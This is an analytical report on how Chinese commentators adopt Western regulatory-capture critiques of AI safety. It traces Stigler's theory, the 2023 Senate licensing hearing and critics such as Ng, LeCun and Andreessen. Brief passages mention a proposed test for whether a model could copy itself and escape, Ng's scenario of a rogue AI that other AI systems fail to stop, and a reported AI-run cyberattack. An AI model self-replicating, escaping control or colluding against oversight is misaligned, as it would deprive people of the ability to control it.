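# How Chinese Commentators Use Western Regulatory-Capture Critiques of AI Safety

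## The capture argument and the terms of the Chinese debate

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms they regulate rather than the public. Since 2023, some Western researchers, investors and officials have applied the idea to AI, arguing that warnings of catastrophic risk (very large-scale harm, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control) help the leading AI companies win rules that burden their rivals. Chinese journalists, scholars and state media have taken up this critique, and some go further and describe AI safety as a means of American dominance.

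On 29 July 2026, the Chinese columnist She Zongming (佘宗明) set out to explain why Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had not signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *奉劝Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸* (2026) relied heavily on American sources. Its title adapts a Buddhist proverb to advise Anthropic that open source is the shore. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, had told the industry to watch Anthropic's every move. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark had said that the company was protecting its commercial interests, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng had said that it need not open its own models but should not stop others from opening theirs. The columnist then compared Anthropic to a maker of safes who runs into the street shouting about thieves and lobbies the authorities to weld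 shut every door that lacks one of its safes.

### Where the theory comes from

The joke draws on a theory of regulation that American economists worked out decades before large language models existed. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the rules mostly work for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that an industry with friends in government would ask for rules instead of cash because newcomers would crowd in to share the cash, whereas rules could keep them out. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and regulation to slow the growth of new firms. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new trunk carrier start since its creation in 1938.

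Stigler's most detailed case is the weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had one, and railways, which were losing freight to trucks, influenced some of them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (trucks were weak competitors over long distances) and where the roads were good. Road quality is a matter of public interest, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. So even in Stigler's most detailed case, both a real hazard and a commercial interest influenced the rule.

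In Stigler's article, small firms can also benefit from regulation, though people often retell the theory as a story of big firms crushing small ones. When Washington rationed imported oil, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Stigler also acknowledged that some rules simply hurt the industry they apply to. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Later critics think he claimed too much, and one, writing in ProMarket fifty years on, puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The political scientist Steven Vogel, also in ProMarket, adds that captured regulators may be intent on removing rules. If he is right, a company that lobbies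 against AI safety rules is as open to the charge of capture as one that lobbies for them.

Stigler says little about people who want a rule for its own sake. Bruce Yandle added them to the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were occasionally afraid that economists would get rid of them. He explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*, Yandle later made the general claim that social regulation lasts when two different groups both demand it, one with a moral argument and one with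 an economic interest.

The bootlegger's profit is not evidence that the Baptist is insincere or that drink is harmless. In the AI debate, the Baptists are independent safety advocates, researchers and organisations that argue for safety rules but are not frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models) and do not speak for them. A critic who shows that a frontier lab would profit from a rule has identified the bootlegger but has not settled whether the rule is a good one.

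### What a fixed cost does

The central economic argument of the capture critique is about fixed costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an American opinion column, objects to compulsory audits because a large company can easily absorb their cost and a startup cannot, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a law requires safety tests before release and that the tests cost every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size.

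| Developer | Annual budget | Share spent if everyone must test | Share spent if only budgets above $100 million must test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Medium | $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| Small | $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Under the first rule, the small developer loses a fifth of its budget and may well leave the market. Under the second, it pays nothing until it grows, and the medium developer has the most to complain about. The burden on each developer therefore depends heavily on where lawmakers set the threshold, a detail that tends to be missing from slogans on either side.

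Evidence from the wider economy looks more like the second rule. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the share of a firm's wage bill that goes to compliance tasks. The share peaks in firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 47% higher than in the smallest firms. It is 18% higher there than in large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* (2024), which attributes the pattern to a combination of fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement. These gaps are far smaller than the two-hundredfold gap in the invented example. They are averages over many kinds of regulation, so they are weak evidence about any particular AI law, but they count against the assumption that small firms always bear the heaviest load.

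A rule can favor established companies and still be worth having. Few people would want medicines to go untested, even though American drug approval favors such companies. The economist Sam Peltzman, as the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relates, points out that proving a medicine safe and effective is expensive, and that established companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators. He says something similar of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and led many smaller ones to exit.

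### Four claims that often travel together

Writers who accuse an AI company of capture may be asserting any of four things:

1. The rule benefits the firm.
2. The firm warns of danger because of that benefit.
3. The warning exaggerates the danger.
4. The warning serves the American state.

A Chinese text is a capture reading if it makes the first two claims, and so explains safety proposals by the commercial interests of the firms behind them. It is a hegemony reading if it makes the fourth claim, and so explains the proposals as a way to maintain American dominance or contain China. Exaggeration can appear with either reading or without them.

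American critics differ in how many of these claims they make. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* responds to a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. It concedes that Amodei may have benevolent intentions and argues only that his proposals would create a cartel that includes Anthropic. A year earlier, Sacks had gone further and made a claim about motive, accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). The following month Yann LeCun, then at Meta, added the claim that the dangers were exaggerated. After Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, he accused such companies of using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules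 that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

LeCun could be right that the studies are weak but wrong about the motive, since people can sincerely believe a weak study. The rules could also favour Anthropic even if he is wrong about the studies. Each claim therefore needs different evidence. Assessing whether Anthropic benefits requires looking at compliance costs and thresholds, assessing the motive requires knowing what people inside the firm believed, and assessing the size of the danger requires technical work. The claim about the American state requires signs that the government wanted the warning or used it.

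That fourth claim has Western roots too. In *AI Risks* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sorted the people who talk about AI into camps. They wrote of those who fear extinction that "these people are serious, and they mean the words they use", although they considered the fear a distraction. They aimed the capture critique at a different camp, which talks about terrorists, national security and a race with China. They argued that rules against such threats would be expensive to comply with and would probably protect the leading companies, and that this camp's rhetoric serves both American tech tycoons and the government agencies and defence contractors around them. They also said that some people in this camp have genuine security concerns. A Chinese reader could easily extend the critique into an argument about American hegemony, but Schneier and Sanders did not do so.

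The safe-maker column fits the capture argument, and She Zongming makes the first two claims at length. Anthropic charges for access to its models by the token, the unit of text a model processes. The columnist argues that the company's valuation before a planned stock-market listing depends on the scarcity of closed frontier models, and that a free model of similar quality would break that business. The columnist also accuses Anthropic of lobbying Washington to restrict Chinese models, but describes the company as using the state against its competitors, whereas in a hegemony reading the warning serves the state's own ends. Ng's newsletter letter of June 2026, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, fits neither pattern. He wrote that Anthropic and the US government had both shown their power to restrict access to frontier models, without treating either as the instrument of the other.

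### The Chinese words

The usual phrase for regulatory capture in this debate is 监管俘获 (*jianguan fuhuo*), which has several close variants because Chinese has more than one word for regulation. The concept reached Chinese readers through economics, long before the AI debate. In the economics forum post *关于管制俘获理论*, miaoshiyang (2004) used the variant 管制俘获 and credited Stigler and Peltzman with the theory that industry captures the lawmakers who write the rules and eventually the officials who enforce them. Chinese Wikipedia's *監管俘虜*, whose last two characters mean "captive", also names Stigler as a main founder. She Zongming plays on the term with 监管捕手, "regulation catcher", and presents it as Anthropic's nickname in Silicon Valley.

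话语权 (*huayuquan*) is harder to translate because the first two characters mean speech or discourse, but the third can mean either a right or a power. The common translation is "discourse power", meaning the ability to set the terms, standards and agenda that others must argue within. A country that writes the technical standard for a dangerous AI model has discourse power over every country that must meet it. 霸权 (*baquan*) means hegemony, the dominance of one power over others, and is nearly always an accusation in Chinese political writing.

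Chinese writers also apply both words to companies, so neither word is enough to identify a hegemony reading. She Zongming writes that Nvidia supports open models because it wants 算力霸权, hegemony in computing power, and that Google and Meta release mature technology to seize 生态话语权, a commanding say over the developer ecosystem. These are criticisms of companies that support open models, and they concern market power. A reader who searched Chinese articles for 霸权 and counted each hit as a charge against Washington would misclassify this column.

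### Who publishes, and with what authority

How much a Chinese text reveals about official thinking depends largely on who issued it. A document from a ministry or from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, states government policy. State media rank next. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and Xinhua is the state news agency. An editorial in *People's Daily*'s own name carries more weight than a guest column. University centres are further from the government. Their scholars may advise officials, but a paper such as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) is a non-binding academic analysis.

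Commercial media carry even less official weight, and they vary widely. Caixin's *Anthropic最强模型解除出口限制 新模型价格不变但成本增高* (2026) is an ordinary business report with a named reporter and editor. It covers the return of two Anthropic models that the company had withdrawn in June under a US government order. Individual columnists and "self-media" accounts (自媒体, small publishers who post on large platforms) speak for themselves. Regulators can order any of these outlets to delete a text, so publication suggests that the authorities tolerate a view, but it is weak evidence that they hold it.

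Counting articles can overstate how many commentators hold a view, because sites republish columns. She Zongming's column appeared on the portal ifeng at 10:30 a.m. and a little over three hours later on the technology site TMTPost, under the title *To Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸* and with the tag 投稿 ("contributed piece").

Two writers' accounts of the statement Amodei published that week in reply to his critics show the difference between reporting and self-media. In *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试* (2026), a news report on the technology site IT168, Li Daili (李代丽) reported Amodei's denial that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. Li wrote that Amodei did want tighter limits on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Li also reported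 Amodei's fear that authoritarian governments might use powerful AI for repression.

The account Bianews had covered the same statement a day earlier in ifeng's *Anthropic CEO：不支持禁止开源模型，因为那远远还不够* (2026). The headline attributes to Anthropic's chief executive a critic's joke that he opposes a ban on open models "because that is far from enough". He did not write this, and the post makes clear further down that it is a joke. The post also omits the statement's mention of authoritarian governments, applies the chip limits to "other countries" instead of China, and says that some of Amodei's other statements are not suitable to print. An ifeng notice below the text states that a user uploaded it and that the platform only provides storage.

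## 2023: Chinese tech media and the proposals to license AI

The argument that She Zongming turned against Anthropic in 2026 took shape in the United States between May and November 2023. It began on 16 May, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government might license the most powerful AI models. AIwire (2023) reported that some people greeted the idea with disdain, while other AI experts applauded it. Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics soon treated the warning and the licensing proposal as parts of the same plan.

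### What Altman proposed

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. He would also set safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would audit the results, so that neither the company nor the agency would be the only judge.

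Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what the threshold for requiring a licence would be. Altman said the easiest measure was compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, but that the threshold would have to change and might fall as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought more accurate but harder to define. When Ossoff asked for examples, he named a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and one that could help create novel biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and not for what models could do at the time.

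Altman proposed a different, lighter framework for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers below the line. He said they would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm. But he wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and he warned that a new agency could impose burdens that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't".

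Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside him, then called that danger regulatory capture, so the critique was on the record from the first day. Marcus supported licensing anyway. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, did not think a new agency was necessary and asked for rules on particular uses of AI. Her position is hard to explain if big companies want licensing because they are big.

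Senator Dick Durbin was struck that large companies were pleading with the Senate to regulate them. Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit makes this less surprising. Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, which is relevant to his personal motive but does not answer criticism of the company's. His enthusiasm for regulation later faded, and by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

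### The memo about moats

Critics already had a motive to point to. On 4 May, twelve days before the hearing, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked internal Google document under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Patel and Ahmad (2023) warned in the post that the document was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and traced the title to Warren Buffett's idea of an economic moat, an advantage that protects a business from competitors. The Chinese term, 护城河, also literally means a moat.

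Sernau's case rested on what had happened since February, when Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers. Someone leaked it within a week, and hobbyists began to adapt it using a technique called LoRA. Adapting a model normally means adjusting all of its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. LoRA stores the adjustment in a compressed form that can be several thousand times smaller, which cuts the cost to about $100 and the time to less than a day. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, spent $300 training it on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online, an early case of distillation. In a test of another, Koala, people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, though ChatGPT did slightly better overall. Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted Google product when a free one of similar quality had no restrictions.

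Sernau did not argue that a licence might keep competitors out if technology no longer did, although that inference is easy to draw. He wanted Google to cooperate with open-source developers and publish the weights of its smaller models, and he called tight control over how people use models "a fiction". His evidence is also narrower than his title. Most of the cheap projects started from a model that Meta had already trained, so they showed that adapting a model had become cheap but did not show that developers could match the next frontier model from scratch.

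The memo helps show what Altman's two thresholds would have done. A compute threshold would probably have exempted a $100 adaptation, unless regulators also counted the computation used to train the original model. A capability threshold, which Altman preferred, would have covered small open models as soon as they became good enough, which Sernau expected them to do. It was therefore more likely to reach OpenAI's cheap competitors. But someone worried only about safety would also choose it, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous however little it cost to make, so Altman's preference is poor evidence about his motive either way.

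### Andreessen's bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the accusation on 6 June in a manifesto available on the firm's site. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, described a text of nearly 7,000 words in which Andreessen urged people to stop "freaking out" about AI.

Andreessen first calls the public fear of AI a moral panic, which may start from a legitimate concern but inflates it into hysteria. He then uses Yandle's model of Baptists and bootleggers to argue that the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He says reformers wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail, but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. He adds that the bootleggers can win even when the Baptists are sincere and right.

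That last concession matters because, if the Baptists are right, the sensible response is to write the rule so that the bootleggers gain less from it. Yandle had kept the two groups separate, but Andreessen argues that many apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, since anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably one. By that test nearly every professional safety researcher is suspect, and by the same reasoning so is a venture capitalist who argues against regulating an industry he invests in.

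He accepts that attacking motives is not enough, and also argues on the merits. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Because it is not alive and has no goals, he considers the idea that it will decide to kill humanity a category error. He also complains that those who fear it offer no testable hypothesis. Even if this answers the most dramatic scenarios, it does not address most of what Altman had proposed. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer, or help someone make a novel pathogen, does not depend on whether the model is alive, and its result can be checked.

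In July he made the commercial accusation more bluntly on a podcast. He said big companies want "a government-protected cartel", with compliance checklists so long that nobody could enter the business without fleets of lawyers and policy staff (Fortune, 2023). This is the fixed-cost argument again, and he did not discuss thresholds in those remarks.

### Ng and LeCun

Andrew Ng's objections hardened over several months. In June, in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, he wrote that scientists he respected had signed the extinction statement. By 25 October he had sought out people who feared extinction to ask how it might happen, and he told readers of The Batch (2023) that sensationalist claims about it would cause serious harm. Five days later, he criticized the companies in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review*. He said some large companies would rather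 not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI To Scare Up* quoted the remark, along with his view that lobbyists had used this fear as a weapon. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quoted him calling licensing a "colossally dumb idea".

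Ng was more careful in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, where he grants that some people who promote fears of AI are sincere. He then lists incentives for the rest: large companies can "pull up the ladder" behind them through licensing or heavy reporting requirements, non-profits can raise money to fight imagined dangers, and individuals can earn speaking fees. A newspaper reader would have learned only about the companies' incentive. These incentives may well exist, but the statement gives no evidence that they caused any particular person's warning.

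Most of the statement is about what to regulate. Ng compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a car or an armed drone. He argues that it makes sense to regulate the drone, but not to assume that a 100-horsepower motor is more dangerous than a 2-horsepower one. He thinks rules based on training compute make that assumption. He would instead regulate applications according to their risk and the number of people they reach, with strict transparency requirements for a company whose chatbot serves 100 million users and few requirements for a project with 100 users.

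The comparison fails if one general model can do many things once it is released, because a regulator of applications would then act too late. Regulating applications is still a real alternative to licensing, and it would put the heaviest duties on companies like OpenAI. The 2023 proposals differ mainly in what would trigger the rule. The effects in the last column are inferences from the proposals.

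| Proposal | What triggers the rule | Likely effect on a small open-model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Training compute or dangerous capabilities | Lighter rules at first, a licence if its model crosses the line |
| Marcus | Release to a very large public | A safety review before wide release |
| Montgomery, for IBM | High-risk uses | Duties vary with the use |
| Ng | Risk of the application and number of users | Few duties until it has many users |

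Ng also tried to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In his scenario, one of the best AI systems goes rogue within a century and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%), other AI systems then fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1%), and the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1%). Multiplying the three figures gives one chance in ten million. He calls the exercise hypothetical and says his assumptions are debatable.

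The result is very sensitive to these figures. If each were ten times higher, the chance would be one in ten thousand. The second step is the shakiest, because developers may train leading systems in similar ways, and a flaw that makes one go rogue could affect the others that are supposed to catch it. The calculation also covers only one scenario. Although Chinese commentators would later quote Ng against Anthropic, he responded to this sort of doubt by asking Congress to fund government agencies to study catastrophic scenarios and estimate their odds. He objected most firmly to rules that restrict open development, and he wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that he had raised this objection in November at meetings of business and government leaders in San Francisco.

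At the end of October, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight after one said* (2023) presented the quarrel as a fight among the best-known people in the field. Meta had interests of its own. Sernau had called it the one clear winner from the leak, since outsiders were now improving its technology for free. Those interests don't make LeCun wrong, but anyone who dismisses Altman's argument because of OpenAI's interests has to explain why they don't dismiss LeCun's for the same reason.

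### The replies

Hassabis said publicly that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, but this settles little because he was one of the accused. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His departure did not fit the claim that big technology companies had invented it.

Hinton's answer counts against the broad version of the charge, that fear of extinction is a corporate product. It counts much less against the narrow version, that some companies found a sincere fear useful and used it in their lobbying, because Yandle's theory allows for sincere believers like Hinton. The open letter of March 2023 also counts against the broad version. Goudarzi reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful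 than OpenAI's best. Such a pause would have held back OpenAI before anyone else.

### How the arguments reached Chinese readers

Ng (吴恩达) had closer ties to China than the other critics. He co-founded Google Brain and later became chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He had also taught Altman at Stanford, as SiliconANGLE noted. Chinese writers who quote him can therefore present him as an insider in both countries' industries, which is harder to do with Andreessen or LeCun (杨立昆).

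Two English-language posts by developer accounts that appear to be Chinese give a glimpse of how news of the events of May 2023 spread. 21CTO's *Why OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls for Licensing Powerful AI Models* reports the Senate testimony as news. It describes a licence for developers of advanced systems such as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and also mentions worries about elections, misinformation and copyright. The description has some basis, because Altman had agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the tools OpenAI was building should need a licence. But he had also told Hirono that the scheme was not for what existing models could do. The post omits that qualification, which makes the proposal look broader than it was and more like a way to protect a product already on sale from competitors.

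The other post, *Google's Internal Memo* by Continuous Delivery 2.0, summarises Sernau's argument that open-source models were overtaking Google and OpenAI. It credits Vicuna with more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard. Sernau was warier, putting Vicuna's "parity" with Bard in quotation marks and calling the evaluation method suspect. The post focuses on what developers could now build, while 21CTO's focuses on what Altman said. Neither post attributes the licensing proposal to OpenAI's commercial interest, so neither makes a regulatory-capture argument, and neither discusses American hegemony.

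Two posts from small accounts do not show what appeared in the outlets that most Chinese readers of technology news would have seen. These include the AI specialists 机器之心 (Synced), 新智元 and 量子位 (QbitAI), the business and technology sites 36氪 (36Kr) and 虎嗅 (Huxiu), and the general news sites 澎湃 (The Paper) and 观察者网 (Guancha). This report has not established whether these outlets translated Ng, LeCun and Andreessen in 2023, endorsed them or added a Chinese angle, or when any of the outlets first mentioned hegemony. It would be unsafe to assume either that they ignored the dispute or that they had already reached the conclusions that some Chinese writers drew in 2026.

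The American originals did link AI safety to American power, so Chinese readers had some material for a hegemony reading, and part of it came from Altman. He told the Senate that AI would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and that the United States should lead. He said that because so few companies make the necessary chips and Washington has power over them, the United States could realistically write some global rules and expect foreign governments to cooperate. This comes close to describing discourse power backed by export controls. He also warned that regulation might slow American industry and let China move faster. But he argued for a global scheme because people can develop AI anywhere, and the testimony does not show that the American government wanted his warning or had a use for it.

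Andreessen is harder to borrow from. His essay ends with a passage on China, quoted in the highlights on buchman.co.il: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He wanted the big American companies to build as fast and aggressively as they could, without capturing their regulators, and he wanted the United States and the West to win. A Chinese writer can still use his argument about cartels, which does not depend on his view of China. But a writer who used it to show that AI safety is a tool of American dominance would be citing a man who wanted that dominance and thought the safety campaign was in its way.

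## 2023–2024: Present harms and the funding of safety groups

Other Western critics shared Ng and Andreessen's distrust of the extinction warnings but wanted more rules for AI developers, not fewer. They argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, exploitative work and the concentration of power in a few companies. In the autumn of 2023, American reporters also criticized one foundation's funding of much of the AI safety advocacy in Washington. Both criticisms reached Chinese readers in some form, though the one about present harms left only faint traces.

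### The distraction argument

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she wrote that the movement was driving the AI research agenda, and that people who said they feared AI had helped create a race to spread harmful systems.

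The following March, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors answered the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Their statement, published by Gebru's institute DAIR (2023), lists three harms that the letter ignored: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread prejudice and falsehood, and a few people gain too much power. They blame longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is among the most important moral tasks, and call it a dangerous ideology.

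Their account of how companies profit from frightening talk doesn't depend on licensing or any other new law. They argue that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" make the systems sound more capable than they are, so people trust the output too readily. In their view, the same phrases also encourage people to blame the system for what it does, when the company that built it is responsible.

The proposed remedies also differed. DAIR wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for their products' output. It also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group concerned with corporate power, argued in its April 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* that companies should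 have to show that their systems do no harm, instead of leaving the public to discover the harm afterwards. Andreessen would have opposed all of this. Ng would have accepted some of the transparency requirements, but not regulation of the model itself.

So a writer can't simply add these critics to a list of experts who reject AI regulation. Their position also doesn't require denying catastrophic risk, although the DAIR statement does call the digital minds imaginary. Müller and Spielkamp restated the argument for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, and said that the group took both long-term and present risks seriously.

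### Whether the warnings crowd out other concerns

The argument assumes that attention is scarce, so people who worry more about extinction will worry less about bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, varying how they presented the risks of AI. Concern about present problems stayed high even among people who had just read dramatic warnings. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

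This is good evidence against the psychological version of the argument, at least over the length of an online experiment. But the critics also worried about lawmakers, whom the experiments did not study. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress had a very short attention span for technology and that people in Washington felt they would get "one shot" before it moved on. If so, a bill about catastrophe could displace a bill about bias even though voters cared about both.

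Testing that claim would mean counting hearings, bills and grants before and after the warnings. There is little evidence so far, and it is not conclusive. The May 2023 Senate hearing at which Altman proposed licensing also dealt with elections, misinformation and copyright, so the warnings had not driven out those subjects by then. That September, by contrast, Senator Mitt Romney said testimony on extinction risks had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul", but a senator who fears extinction may still vote for a law against biased algorithms.

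### Traces in Chinese philosophy

Chinese readers could find at least one attack on longtermism in their own language. Xu Zhuanxu (許顓頊) translated *Understanding 'longtermism'*, an essay by the philosopher and former longtermist Émile Torres (2022), and lists 4 September 2022 as the access date for the original. The translated subtitle keeps the accusation that longtermism is a dangerous ideology fuelled by eugenics and capitalism. Torres later told an agency reporter that longtermism rests on principles that people once used to justify mass murder, as the English-language Taipei Times (2023) reported. The translation is weak evidence of influence, since its readership is unknown.

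Work in Chinese academic philosophy parallels the Western critiques more than it borrows from them. Du Yanyong (杜严勇) organised a group of papers on the ethical governance of AI in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, a Chinese journal of the philosophy of science and technology. In one of them, Yang Jin (杨进) and Du examined "ethics washing" (伦理漂洗), in which an organisation professes ethical principles for show. According to the editor's note, they analysed the hypocrisy of its motives and the falsity of its results, then proposed ways to govern the practice.

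Like the capture critique, an accusation of ethics washing casts doubt on companies' sincerity, but the suspected behaviour is almost the opposite. A company guilty of ethics washing makes promises so that it can avoid doing much, while one guilty of capture asks for binding rules. The note mentions neither extinction nor any Western critic.

Gebru and Bender asked for legal duties, partly because they did not trust companies to restrain themselves. The demand for regulation is softer in the editor's note. The editor divides AI governance into ethical and legal branches, and expects the ethical branch to stay important for a long time because it is more flexible and adapts faster. There is too little evidence to show whether other Chinese ethicists took up Gebru and Bender's argument, or whether those who did kept the call for binding law.

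### The money behind the advocates

The complaint about funding is easier to document. Effective altruists look for problems that are "important, neglected, and tractable" (Fortune, 2024). A disaster that could kill everyone, and that few people were working to prevent, ranks high on the first two tests, so part of the movement turned to AI. The movement's largest funder of AI work was Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Pirate Wires reported in July 2026 that the foundation had just committed $160 million, its largest AI research grant yet.

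Politico found in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime with Senator Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

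The foundation also supported the organisations that Congress turned to for advice. It gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence extinction statement that Altman signed. In the spring of 2023, it gave more than $15 million to RAND, a research institute with close ties to the American government, for work on AI and biosecurity. A second article, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted the view that the money for AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided".

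The story involved ties to the frontier labs as well as a rich donor's strong opinions. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined an early investment round in Anthropic. One of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Another, Holden Karnofsky, was married to the company's president and had once shared a home with its chief executive. The AI researcher Deborah Raji combined the capture critique with the distraction argument. She feared that experts with this funding would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic by pushing for licensing, which only a few companies could cope with. She also thought they would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

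The funders denied it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the OpenAI grant had bought no equity and that the board member had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic investment to philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document only partly matches his account. It said that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

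Levine replied that licensing rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but spare start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian answered that any limit on who may work on risky AI favours the companies already doing it. Both can be right, because a start-up that hopes to overtake OpenAI will eventually have to build models powerful enough to fall under the rules.

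Two details in the article fit badly with the idea that the labs were directing all this. First, licensing had support outside the companies four weeks before Altman endorsed it in the Senate. By 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Politico describes as a well-known effective altruist, was circulating a licensing proposal. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that it was not final. Second, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to the foundation, said in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

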